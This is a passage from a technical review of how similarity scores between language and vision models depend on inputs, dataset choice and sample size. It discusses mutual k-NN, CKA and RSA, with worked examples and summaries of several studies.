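Wolfram and Schein examined the neighbours and found that early and late layers tended to group random strings by their last few characters. A string ending in "Uc", for example, was generally close to others with the same ending. The web texts that ended with a line about Twitter formed a similar group, but random strings have no subject or style that could explain the grouping instead.

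An invented example with six strings shows how this removes the diagonal. Three strings end in "4Uc", "qUc" and ";Uc", and the other three in "8k%", "Zk%" and "mk%". With *k* = 2, any layer that groups strings by their last two characters gives each string the same two neighbours. Suppose that the early and late layers of models P and Q do this, and that their middle layers arrange the strings in unrelated ways. The expected mutual k-NN scores are then:

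| | Q early | Q middle | Q late |
|---|---|---|---|
| P early | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| P middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P late | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

A score of 0.4 is the chance level (2/5). P's early layer matches Q's late layer as well as it matches Q's early one, so there is no progression with depth. Yet the average is 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.6 off it, so comparing the two averages, as Wolfram and Schein did on web text, could suggest a diagonal pattern where there is none. For random strings they relied on heat maps, which do show the high scores in the corners.

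### How high a score endings can produce

If the strings in the real dataset use the 94 letters, digits and punctuation marks on an English keyboard, there are 8,836 possible two-character endings, and only about one string in five shares its ending with another. On average, a string shares its last character with about 22 others. Most of a string's ten neighbours must therefore resemble it more loosely, perhaps only in the last character.

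Suppose that two models both place those 22 strings nearest, but order them in unrelated ways. By the same reasoning as for the chance level, the expected score is then about

$$\frac{10}{22}\approx 0.45$$

The two models' similarity score is about ninety times the chance level of 0.005. But a short program that compared only final characters, and broke ties at random, would score about 0.45 against either model. A high score on random strings can show that two models respond to the same superficial feature, but is poor evidence that they represent meaning in the same way. Similarities among the inputs caused the same problem with untrained image classifiers.

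Wolfram and Schein found this mechanism by inspecting neighbours. Giving all the strings the same last ten characters would test it directly. If the scores in early and late layers fell to near chance, the endings would explain most of the agreement.

### Why early and late layers but not middle ones

The grouping in early layers is unsurprising, because strings with the same final token usually start with the same last-token vector, as do benchmark prompts that share a template. One model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may treat "Uc" as one token while another's splits it into "U" and "c", but strings with the same ending tend to start close together in both models.

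In late layers, the final token's activation has to yield a prediction of the next token. The earlier part of a random string helps little with this, so the prediction may depend mostly on the last few characters. Models trained on similar text could then group the strings in similar ways. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that late-layer similarity is linked to the output, since it found that linear maps between models preserved performance only when applied to the final one or two layers, and that success depended on how compatible the tokenizers were.

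Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) provide evidence about the middle layers in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They studied last-token activations in five base models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their inputs were 20-word sequences from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection of text. For comparison, they shuffled all the words in each collection and cut sequences from the result, which kept the usual word frequencies but had no grammar or consistent topic.

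Cheng and colleagues estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring representations vary. On ordinary text it rose to a peak, mostly between about layers 7 and 20 of 32, although one model peaked later. On shuffled text it stayed low at every layer. Untrained models had no peak either. The researchers conclude that the peak reflects linguistic processing.

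On ordinary text, inputs also had similar neighbours across models in the layers at the peak, as measured by Information Imbalance. If linguistic processing produces this similarity, the similarity should be weaker on random strings, which fits Wolfram and Schein's result. But Cheng and colleagues did not compare models with each other on shuffled text. A low dimension alone doesn't imply that models disagree, because two models could arrange the inputs in the same simple way. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama, Mistral and Pythia had broadly similar dimension curves on six prompts with shuffled tokens, but similar curves don't show whether the models arranged the tokens alike.

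Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect whether a sentence contained a given word. The classifiers' accuracy fell sharply after the first few layers and tended to rise again after the peak. This result best matches the pattern on random strings, because it suggests that superficial information is easiest to read from early and late layers.

Other studies found that information about the current word declines towards the final layers. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026), nearly all of a token's nearest neighbours in early and middle layers were other occurrences of the same word. By the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied vocabularies. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) found that a language model's representations of "is", "are", "was" and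 "were" became increasingly mixed together. On ordinary text, this may happen because the same word can lead to many different predictions, depending on context. Random strings provide no such context, so their endings could still determine the representations in late layers. This would not explain why the middle layers stop grouping strings by their endings.

### Real words without grammar, and grammar without real words

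Random strings remove both word meaning and sentence structure. Wu and Khosla removed them separately, starting from 750 human-written sentences. About 60% of these came from SICK's image and video descriptions and from ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories.

A word list made from "The turtle is following the fish" keeps only the content words and shuffles them, giving "fish following turtle". A jabberwocky sentence, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, keeps the grammar but replaces the content words with nonwords, as in "The tordle is bollowing the fesh" (nonwords invented for this example). A nonword list keeps only the nonwords and shuffles them, giving "fesh tordle bollowing". Wu and Khosla generated their nonwords with a program that matches the length and typical letter patterns of the original words. They also made three versions that replaced only one noun, one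 verb or one adjective.

Both models read the same version, and Wu and Khosla again applied RSA at the second-to-last layer:

| Input | Real content words | Sentence structure | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sentences | Yes | Yes | Highest |
| One word replaced | All but one | Yes | About 0.48 |
| Word lists | Yes | No | 0.38 |
| Jabberwocky sentences | No | Yes | 0.34 |
| Nonword lists | No | No | 0.31 |

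Wu and Khosla show the score for natural sentences only as a bar in a chart, but it is the highest score, so it must be at least about 0.48. Turning natural sentences into word lists therefore lowered RSA by at least 0.10, while turning jabberwocky sentences into nonword lists lowered it by only 0.03. Sentence structure seems to increase agreement mainly when the words are real. The lists are also shorter and lack function words, such as "the" and "is", which may explain some of the difference.

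Word lists still carry some shared meaning. A list with "fish" and "turtle" is recognisably about animals, so models can represent its topic similarly without any grammar. Cheng and colleagues used shuffled sequences that mix words from a whole collection, which removes most of this information.

Procrustes and linear predictivity gave the same pattern. Wu and Khosla also used sentences and lists that Regev and colleagues wrote for a 2024 study of the brain's language network. Agreement at the second-to-last layer was again highest for natural sentences, but it differed less among word lists, jabberwocky sentences and nonword lists, possibly because these word lists combine words from different sentences and so are less likely to have a single topic.

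### What models can share about nonwords

The expected RSA between unrelated representations is about 0, so 0.31 on nonword lists is substantial agreement. Some of it may arise because Wu and Khosla replaced each word with the same nonword throughout the dataset. If "tordle" replaces "turtle" in one list, for example, it does so in all of them. Two nonword lists therefore share an item when their source sentences share a content word, and models can detect the repetition without information about the item's meaning. Many of the source sentences are simple descriptions and stories, which probably reuse common words.

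Models may also represent similar spellings in similar ways. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) examined the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer. Some tokens had neighbours that began with the same letter, such as "z" or "G", and models of the same family often had similar local arrangements of tokens. Those arrangements can carry over to lists of nonwords if the tokenizer splits the nonwords into familiar fragments. But the strongest similarities were within families such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, and most of Wu and Khosla's pairs combine models from different families.

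Input length may also affect measured similarity. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared versions of 164 programming problems in different languages, using averaged activations from CodeLlama-7B. The cosine similarity between two versions depended strongly on the ratio of their lengths. With CKA on the activations of individual tokens, length explained 83% less of the variation, and its effect reversed direction.

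A very large activation on the first token can make this dependence on length stronger. Let *m* be the first token's activation, and suppose that it is about the same for every text. The average over *n* tokens is

$$\bar x=\frac{m}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=2}^{n}x_t$$

The first term is *m*/10 for a ten-token text and *m*/20 for a twenty-token text. If *m* is much larger than the other activations, length becomes the main difference between texts. Subtracting the dataset's average doesn't remove the effect, because the term varies with *n*. Two models with such first tokens could have a high RSA on nonword lists only because both separate short lists from long ones.

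Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, ran into this first-token problem. When he averaged over all tokens, almost any two words had a cosine similarity of about 1.000, including pairs chosen at random. He therefore excluded the first token as well as special tokens, such as markers for the start of a text. Wu and Khosla excluded special tokens but not the first ordinary token.

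The size of the problem differs between models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B were around 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40. In models with such large values in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that these activations compress representations into few directions, and finds that the compression appears when the start token's activation becomes extreme in the middle layers. Wu and Khosla's main scores come from the second-to-last layer, where the effect may be weaker.

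The choice of measure matters here as well. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, an encoder-decoder model, with those of untrained versions:

| Measure | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Mutual k-NN | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

He attributes the trained models' low CKA to a few coordinates with very large values. Procrustes gave the same reversed order as CKA. The comparison covered only one pair of models and a small set of words, but it suggests that a result can hold under both RSA and Procrustes and still depend partly on a few dominant coordinates.

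### Agreement within a single text

The comparisons so far depend on how models arrange many texts relative to one another, so an ending, a repeated nonword or a difference in length can raise the score. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, avoided this by comparing models on the tokens within one document. They measured the attention each token received, averaged over the model's attention heads and over positions in the text. They then removed the effect of each token's position and correlated the resulting values between models.

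Among models that use the Pythia tokenizer, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. Shuffled characters fell between shuffled words and random tokens. The models still treated individual tokens partly alike when the text had no meaning. Neither the text's ending nor a shared preference for certain positions can explain this. The scrambled documents covered fewer characters than the real ones, so Maiorca and colleagues treat the sizes of the drops from shuffled words to shuffled characters and random tokens as provisional.

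A larger comparison of 67 models gave a similar result. Average agreement between two models was 0.76 on natural documents and 0.41 on generated ones, which consisted of a repeated sentence, random DNA letters or rows of random symbols. Agreement fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared values from two different documents. These scores concern attention, so they don't show that the models' activations are similar, but they make it less likely that all agreement on nonsense is an artefact of how researchers compare collections of texts.

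### Two descriptions of depth

Wolfram and Schein found that agreement on random strings was high in early layers, low in the middle and high again in late layers. Wu and Khosla found that, with their own sentences, agreement on nonsense fell further below agreement on natural sentences in later layers than in the first. Under RSA, this gap narrowed over the earliest layers and then widened until near the output. Under Procrustes and linear predictivity, it grew until the middle layers and then stayed roughly constant. When they used the sentences from Regev and colleagues, agreement on nonword lists was at least as high as on natural sentences in the earliest layers, but after that agreement was highest on natural sentences.

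Both studies found that meaningless input can produce strong agreement in early layers. They differ mainly about late layers, where Wolfram and Schein's scores recover but Wu and Khosla's gap between natural sentences and nonsense does not close. Both findings could be true, because the gap would remain if agreement on natural sentences rose as much as agreement on nonsense, or more.

Pooling could explain much of the difference. Under mean pooling, the last token of a 70-token random string contributes only 1/70 of the average, so grouping by the final characters would largely disappear. Wu and Khosla's scores would then not show this grouping even if it returned late in their models.

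The measure could hide it too. Suppose again that two models group random strings by their last character and otherwise arrange them in unrelated ways. Only a share *p* = 1/94 of all pairs of strings have the same last character. If these pairs have the smallest distances in both models, the expected RSA is

$$3p(1-p)\approx 0.03$$

The same grouping that gives a mutual k-NN score of about 0.45 would barely affect an RSA score. Measures also differed when Cheng and colleagues compared layers. Neither RSA nor neighbour overlap gave interpretable results, while CKA broadly agreed with Information Imbalance.

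The models and inputs also differ. Half of Wu and Khosla's models are encoders, which do not predict the next token, so their late layers are less likely to depend on how a text ends. Wu and Khosla's nonwords follow English spelling and their jabberwocky sentences keep English grammar, so both give middle layers more to process than random characters do. They also compared layers only at the same relative depth, so their curves can't show whether one model's early layers resemble another's late layers, which is the pattern that replaced the diagonal on random strings.

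Applying mean pooling and RSA to the random strings, one change at a time, would show how much of the late agreement depends on each.

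## Whether the ranking of model pairs survives a change of dataset

The same two models can have different similarity scores on web pages, mathematics problems and random strings, but for some purposes only the order of the scores matters. Suppose an engineer wants a second model to check the answers of a first, and wants it to represent text as differently as possible. The engineer only needs to know which candidate is least similar to the first model. If every candidate's score fell by a third on another dataset, their order would stay the same, and so would the engineer's choice. A pair's score is its absolute similarity, and how that score compares with those of other pairs is its relative similarity.

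### Scores can fall while the ranking holds

Three invented models, P, Q and R, form three pairs. Suppose that their CKA scores on three datasets are:

| Model pair | Encyclopedia | Novels | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| P and R | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Q and R | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Every score is at least a third lower on the novels than on the encyclopedia, but the order of the pairs is the same, and the correlation between the two columns is 1. On the exam questions, the average score is the same as on the encyclopedia, but P is now more similar to R than to Q, and the correlation between those two columns is 0.5.

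An average over model pairs doesn't show whether the ranking has changed. Gabriel and colleagues compared five models on two sets of texts and found average scores of 0.64 and 0.65, but the ten model pairs could still have ranked differently on each set. Similarly, Usama and Chang report that average CKA over 91 model pairs was higher on hard problems than on easy ones, but that doesn't show whether the same pairs were the most similar on both.

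Adding a third linear model to the encyclopedia example shows how a ranking can reverse. Model *f* outputs a text's topic and tone, *g* outputs its topic and formality, and the new model, *h*, outputs its tone and formality. By the same covariance formula, *f* has a CKA of 0.9 with *g* and 0.22 with *h* on the encyclopedia, where topic varies most. On the film reviews, where tone and formality vary most, *f* has a CKA of 0.1 with *g* and 0.67 with *h*.

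### Sixty-four vision models on 23 datasets

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) tested how stable the relative similarity of 64 vision models is across 23 datasets, which ranged from everyday objects to flowers, aircraft, textures and medical images. The models had three kinds of training objective. Supervised models learn to assign labels to images, image-text models learn to match images with captions, and self-supervised models learn from unlabelled images, for example by reconstructing missing parts.

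For each dataset, the researchers recorded one layer of every model and calculated linear CKA for all 2,016 model pairs. This gives a list of 2,016 scores per dataset. They then calculated the correlation between the lists for every two datasets, 253 correlations in all:

$$r_{AB}=\text{corr}(s_A,\,s_B)$$

Here $s_A$ is the list of scores on dataset *A*, and $s_B$ is the list on dataset *B*, with the model pairs in the same order. If every score on *B* is 0.2 lower than on *A*, the correlation is still 1.

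The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across pairs of datasets. Ciernik and colleagues used the ordinary Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, so this figure describes the ranking only indirectly. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve on both datasets, the probability that two randomly chosen model pairs are in the same order on both is

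$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

At the average correlation between datasets (*r* = 0.756), the chance that two model pairs rank in the same order on both datasets is 77%, compared with 50% for random ordering. The figure is 72% when the correlation is one standard deviation below average and 84% when it is one above. One dataset is therefore a useful guide to the ranking on another, but roughly a quarter of the comparisons are reversed.

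The paper reports in its results section that the ordering of model pairs is largely consistent across datasets, but states in its conclusion that pairwise similarities rarely transfer from one dataset to another. These statements seem to conflict, but both are reasonable if the first is about relative similarity and the second is about absolute similarity.

#### Which model pairs move

Model pairs with very high or very low average similarity had similar scores on all the datasets, while pairs in the middle varied more. This is partly because CKA never exceeds 1, so a pair that averages 0.95 can't vary much, whereas a pair that averages 0.5 can vary widely in either direction. Even so, near-duplicates on some datasets are likely to be near-duplicates on others, while the order of moderately similar pairs is less reliable. Mostly the same pairs had middling averages when Ciernik and colleagues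 replaced linear CKA with RSA or with a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours.

The training objective best predicted how consistent similarities were across datasets. Similarities that involved self-supervised models were the most consistent, and those between an image-text model and a supervised model were the least. Architecture made little difference, since transformers and convolutional networks (an older design for images) were about equally consistent. Similarities between models of similar size were slightly more consistent.

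These groups differ in more than their objective. For example, only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet, was supervised. The spread of scores within a group also affects its correlation. If all the pairs in a group score between 0.80 and 0.85, small differences can change their order, but the same differences would hardly change the order in a group with scores from 0.2 to 0.9. Self-supervised models learn from very different tasks, and Ciernik and colleagues mention this variety as a possible reason for their consistency.

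They offer two other explanations. Supervised and image-text models may learn features tied to the categories in their training data, which are less useful for images outside those categories. Alternatively, the difference may come from the choice of layer, because the layer they used for self-supervised models may be further from the final task than the layers they used for the other models.

#### Which datasets agree

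Consistency was highest among datasets of varied everyday images. A dataset of aircraft photographs and two medical datasets, of eye scans and tissue samples, correlated weakly with almost every other dataset. Even ImageNet-1k, the standard benchmark for image classifiers, was somewhat inconsistent with other datasets, especially CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of very small images.

An earlier study, *Wild Comparisons* (Brown, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024), found more stable rankings. It compared models on data unlike their training data and on narrow subsets of it, such as a single class. Similarity scores changed, but relative similarities, such as whether model A is more similar to B than C is, changed little "for reasonable datasets". Ciernik and colleagues note that this study covered only a few models. The two studies' results are compatible if "reasonable" means fairly close to the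 models' training data, which would exclude tissue samples for most vision models.

### Similarity and differences in accuracy

Even a stable ranking is of limited use if it is unrelated to what the models do. Ciernik and colleagues compared each model pair's CKA on a dataset with the difference in the two models' accuracy on it. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, and on datasets that test visual structure, such as textures, more similar models had much closer accuracy. On ImageNet-1k the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. Correlations varied widely across other datasets of diverse everyday images and were consistently low on specialised datasets, such as the medical ones.

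Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain many useful cues, so models can succeed by using different ones. Models may all have to rely on the same few details to distinguish closely related flowers. Two models can both be right 80% of the time and make different mistakes, so a test based on differences in accuracy covers only one aspect of their behaviour.

### Twenty-three language models and four probe datasets

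Potter and colleagues investigated whether the similarity between two language models predicts how well they cooperate. They used 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi. They measured similarity on four datasets, citing Ciernik and colleagues' finding that it can depend on the dataset. The inputs were 1,000 Wikipedia texts from WikiText, 1,319 math problems from GSM8K, 1,000 problems from the harder benchmark MATH, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA. For each dataset, they averaged linear CKA over all pairs of layers, one from each model.

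The scores from GSM8K and WikiText agreed less with each other than those from most other pairs of datasets. This makes sense, because GSM8K consists of short word problems in school arithmetic, while WikiText covers a wide range of subjects in encyclopedic prose.

The models then played four games in pairs:

- In word guessing, one model gave a one-word hint for a secret word and the other had to guess it.
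- In the public good game, both could pay into a shared pot that grew by 30% and was then split equally.
- In divide-a-dollar, each asked for a share of a dollar, and neither got anything if the requests added up to more than a dollar.
- In the Keynesian beauty contest, each tried to name the number closest to two-thirds of the average of both numbers.

Potter and colleagues predicted the results of each game from CKA, using a regression that allows for some models doing better than others with any partner. The table shows the predicted improvement when CKA rises from 0 to 1:

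| Game | WikiText | GSM8K | MATH | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | 88.2% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 59.4% |
| Public good | 34.8% | 32.4% | 33.0% | 29.8% |
| Divide-a-dollar | 29.9% | 15.3% | 16.2% | 13.7% |
| Beauty contest | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 3.4% |

All 16 effects were positive and statistically significant, so the link between similarity and cooperation held on all four probe datasets. On all four, more similar models also produced less varied writing when they brainstormed together.

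Potter and colleagues conclude that the size of the effect doesn't differ between datasets, although the estimate for divide-a-dollar is about twice as large with WikiText as with any other. The estimates also depend on how widely the CKA scores are spread, so a larger one doesn't necessarily mean that WikiText predicts cooperation better. If one dataset ranked the model pairs exactly as another did but compressed their scores into half the range, the effect per unit of CKA would be twice as large. Comparing the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in CKA for each dataset would avoid this problem.

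#### Why this doesn't contradict the vision study

Potter and colleagues contrast their result with Ciernik and colleagues' finding that the link between similarity and behaviour depends on the dataset. But in Ciernik and colleagues' vision study, each new dataset supplied both the images for measuring similarity and the task for measuring accuracy. Potter and colleagues changed only the texts for measuring similarity and used the same game results throughout. They found that four different measurements of similarity predict the same behaviour, which could be true even if similarity did not predict other behaviours.

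It also does not show that the four datasets rank the model pairs in the same way. If two sets of similarity scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with cooperation, their correlation with each other could be anything from −0.5 to 1. Similarity on each dataset could therefore reflect a different part of what makes models cooperate.

#### Pairs of identical models

The 23 models form 253 pairs of different models. The study's total of 276 also includes each model paired with itself. These self-pairs tend to score high on any dataset, so including them can make the datasets seem to agree more than they do. Suppose the 23 self-pairs score 0.4 higher than the rest on two datasets, and scores otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between the datasets would be about 0.55, even though the other 253 pairs' scores on one dataset would be uncorrelated with their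 scores on the other.

Identical pairs could also affect the link between similarity and cooperation, since a model may be good at guessing its own hints. Potter and colleagues tested this with the WikiText scores and found that similarity still predicted cooperation after they controlled for whether the models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size. Closely related models can raise the correlation between datasets just as identical ones can, but models from the same family don't always score high. The least similar pair on WikiText was two Gemma 3 models, with a CKA of 0.106.

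### Smaller changes of ranking in other language studies

Klabunde and colleagues directly compared rankings of language-model pairs and found a rank correlation of 0.34 between Winogrande and HumanEval. By the same bell-curve calculation, any two of their 55 model pairs, chosen at random, would be in the same order on both benchmarks about 62% of the time, compared with 77% in the vision study.

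That gap is not a fair comparison of text with images, because Klabunde and colleagues averaged over several measures, used only two datasets, and chose models of about the same size. A single unusual model also has a large effect on so few pairs. GPT-J, which stood out on HumanEval but not on Winogrande, is in ten of the 55 pairs. The choice of dataset also affects how much the choice of measure matters, since the measures agreed better on HumanEval (average correlation 0.65) than on Winogrande (0.35).

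*Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for use in search, on five document collections covering subjects such as Covid-19, finance and scientific claims. With CKA, models from the same family generally clustered together on all five. The researchers also gave each model 25 search queries per collection and compared the models' top ten passages for each query. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of passages both had retrieved by the number that at least one had retrieved.

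Three models from different developers, bge-large, UAE and mxbai, were highly similar on every collection. The closest match to OpenAI's larger embedding model was usually a Mistral-based one, even though the overlap between their results fell from about 0.6 on one of the smaller collections (between seven and eight shared passages) to 0.18 on the largest (about three). Here the score fell sharply but the ranking largely held. For Cohere's model, however, the closest match was different on each of the five collections.

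This resembles the pattern among vision models, where the most similar pairs were stable and moderately similar ones were not. But with only 25 queries, chance alone could change the order of models with nearly equal scores. Embedding models also learn to place related texts close together, which may make their rankings more or less stable than those of ordinary language models.

### What carries over from images to text

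The vision study's most general result, that the ranking changes less than the scores but still changes, probably applies to language models too. This result follows from how the measures work, and both Klabunde and colleagues and Caspari and colleagues found changes in ranking. The correlation of 0.756 doesn't apply to language models, because it depends on the particular models and datasets. It would be higher for a collection with many near-copies and lower for one whose models are all equally similar to each other.

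The finding about training objectives is harder to apply to language models. Ciernik and colleagues chose vision models partly because their objectives vary more than those of language models, most of which learn to predict the next token. The closest equivalents in text are the differences between encoders and next-token predictors, both of which Wu and Khosla included, and between base and instruction-tuned models. The effect of instruction tuning on Gemma-2-9B was visible on instructions but not on web text, so adding tuned models to a comparison could make the rankings on web text and on benchmarks differ more.

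Architecture might also matter more for language than it did for vision. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compared small transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one step at a time. Across several artificial tasks, the recurrent networks were consistently more similar to each other than to the transformers. The gap was largest on a bracket-matching task, where similarity was 0.90 between the recurrent networks and 0.55 to 0.68 between a recurrent network and a transformer. However, the transformers performed much worse under the same training, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in performance.

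With text, unlike images, a template or common ending can affect models with different tokenizers differently when the last token represents the whole text. This could change the ranking of model pairs as well as their similarity scores. A ranking based on early layers also needn't match one based on late layers. The vision study used one layer per model, while Potter and colleagues averaged over all layers.

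A stronger test for language would combine the vision study's method with controlled datasets. It would use dozens of models and perhaps 20 datasets, each with the same number of texts of similar length, and would leave out pairs of identical models. The grids that Wolfram and Schein made for 24 models on several datasets could provide a start.

Such a test would also need two separate samples from each dataset, to show how much the ranking changes by chance. If *q* is the correlation between the scores from two samples of the same dataset, the correlation between datasets *A* and *B* is roughly

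$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_A\,q_B}$$

If *q* were 0.9 on both of Klabunde and colleagues' benchmarks, the true correlation would be about 0.38, so the models would rank very differently on common-sense and programming prompts. If *q* were only 0.4, the true correlation would be about 0.85, and most of the apparent change in ranking would be noise.

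## How the number and density of inputs change the score

Two samples from one dataset show how much a score varies by chance only if they are the same size. With *k* fixed at 10, two models usually have a lower mutual k-NN score on 20,000 web pages than on 2,000 pages from the same collection. This is mainly because each text has closer neighbours in a larger sample, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions to get the same score.

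### From a thousand candidates to fifteen million

The best-known experiment behind the Platonic representation hypothesis used a small sample of 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. They measured similarity using mutual k-NN with *k* = 10, counting a neighbour as shared when the image and the caption came from the same pair. Language models that predicted text better tended to agree more with the vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

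*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept these 1,024 pairs but searched for their neighbours in much larger pools. One pool had a million Wikipedia pairs, and the other had 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. The main comparison was between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama-3B.

As the pool grew from 1,024 to 15 million inputs, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10 neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1. The score stayed stable when *k* was always 1% of the pool, which is about ten neighbours in the smallest pool and 150,000 in the largest.

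In a small pool, an input may have the same poor nearest neighbour in both models because the pool contains nothing better. If a pool contains only a fish soup recipe and an apple cake recipe, each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour in both models. In a pool of 10,000 recipes, the fish soup's nearest neighbour might be an onion soup in one model and a fish pie in the other. Both are better neighbours than the apple cake, but they no longer match.

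Koepke and colleagues confirmed that neighbours got closer as the pool grew from 1,024 to a million. The average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour in OpenLlama rose from 0.50 to 0.76. For images in DINOv2, it rose from 0.80 to 0.91.

They tested other explanations for the falling scores. They reselected the best pair of layers for each pool size, tried other vision and language models, and replaced the million Wikipedia captions with generated descriptions averaging 478 words. The longer descriptions raised the scores, but in every test the scores still fell as the pool grew.

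The size of the pool affected both the scores and whether stronger language models agreed more with DINOv2. That trend disappeared with a million candidates and *k* = 10, but returned when *k* was 1% of the pool.

### What a fixed *k* measures

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that two models sort texts into the same 50 equally large topics, but arrange the texts within each topic in unrelated ways. Among *n* texts, each text shares its topic with *n*/50 − 1 others. If there are at least *k* of these, the expected score is

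$$\frac{k}{n/50-1}$$

With *k* = 10, the score falls from 0.26 on 2,000 texts to 0.025 on 20,000, although the models' representations match only on topic in both samples. Raising *k* to 100 on the larger sample brings the score back to 0.25.

Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) rescales mutual k-NN so that chance agreement becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1. In the example with topics, the rescaled scores are 0.25 and 0.025, so the gap remains. Dividing by the chance level would nearly close the gap in this example, since both scores are about 50 times chance. But two identical models always score 1, so their ratio to chance would rise from 200 to 2,000.

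The image–text result looks different depending on how the scores are corrected for chance. The score falls from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, but as a multiple of the chance level it rises from about 14 to about 12,000. The two models therefore still agree far more often than unrelated ones would, even in the larger pool. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would have the same neighbours in a pool of any size, so an overlap of about 1% shows only partial, coarse agreement.

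Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, derived a more general explanation of the effect. A text's *k* nearest neighbours in the first model all lie within a certain distance of it. The score falls when some of these neighbours are not among the *k* nearest in the second model. As the pool grows and *k* stays the same, that distance shrinks, so a smaller difference between the models' distances is enough to change which texts count as neighbours. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fall in image–text scores comes at least partly from this change of scale.

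They tested the effect on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, with *k* = 10. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope of the score against the number of photographs depended on the kind of model pair. A slope of −1 means that the score falls as fast as chance, and a slope of 0 means that it doesn't change. The last column below converts each slope into the effect of a tenfold increase in inputs:

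| Model pair | Median slope | Share of the score left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia-410M language models with different random seeds | −0.01 | 98% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 62% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 27% |
| Unrelated representations | −1.00 | 10% |

### Pairs of language models

Koepke and colleagues argue that the measure alone doesn't explain the fall in image–text scores, because scores for pairs of models with the same kind of input fell much less. These scores at most halved over the range of pool sizes where the image–text score with *k* = 1 fell fiftyfold.

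One pair, OpenLlama-3B and OpenLlama-13B, consists of two language models. With *k* = 1, their score stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the pool grew to a million captions, so even at that size both models chose the same nearest neighbour for about 60% of the captions. This is strong agreement on fine distinctions, but the models come from the same family and differ mainly in size. The Pythia models have even more in common, since they differ only in their random seeds. Neither result shows how stable the score would be for models from different families, such as Llama and Gemma.

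Language models from different developers agree closely on small pools. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with the embedding model NV-Embed-v2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia captions, but did not repeat the comparison on a larger pool. Mutual k-NN was around 0.5 for many pairs of layers, while the best score between Qwen3-8B and a vision model was 0.143.

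Agreement between unrelated text models may fall as the pool of inputs grows. Caspari and colleagues found much less overlap between two embedding models' search results on their largest document collection than on the smaller ones, although the collections also differed in subject.

RSA can also be used to compare models on fine distinctions. Koepke and colleagues gave generated descriptions of photographs to six language models from several families, and RSA within each class of object was 0.94 to 0.98. Wu and Khosla's models reached only 0.50 on groups of sentences with the same meaning, but Koepke and colleagues used much longer texts and chose the best-matching layers for each pair of models. The choice of text clearly affected the scores. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, RSA between language models was 0.92 to 0.99 with generated descriptions of any length, but only 0.75 for a pair from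 different families with the original short captions.

A direct test would use two unrelated language models, a million ordinary texts and several values of *k*. Until someone runs this test, the slope for pairs of vision models is a reasonable guess for unrelated language models, and the slope for the Pythia models is probably the best case.

### Several captions for one image

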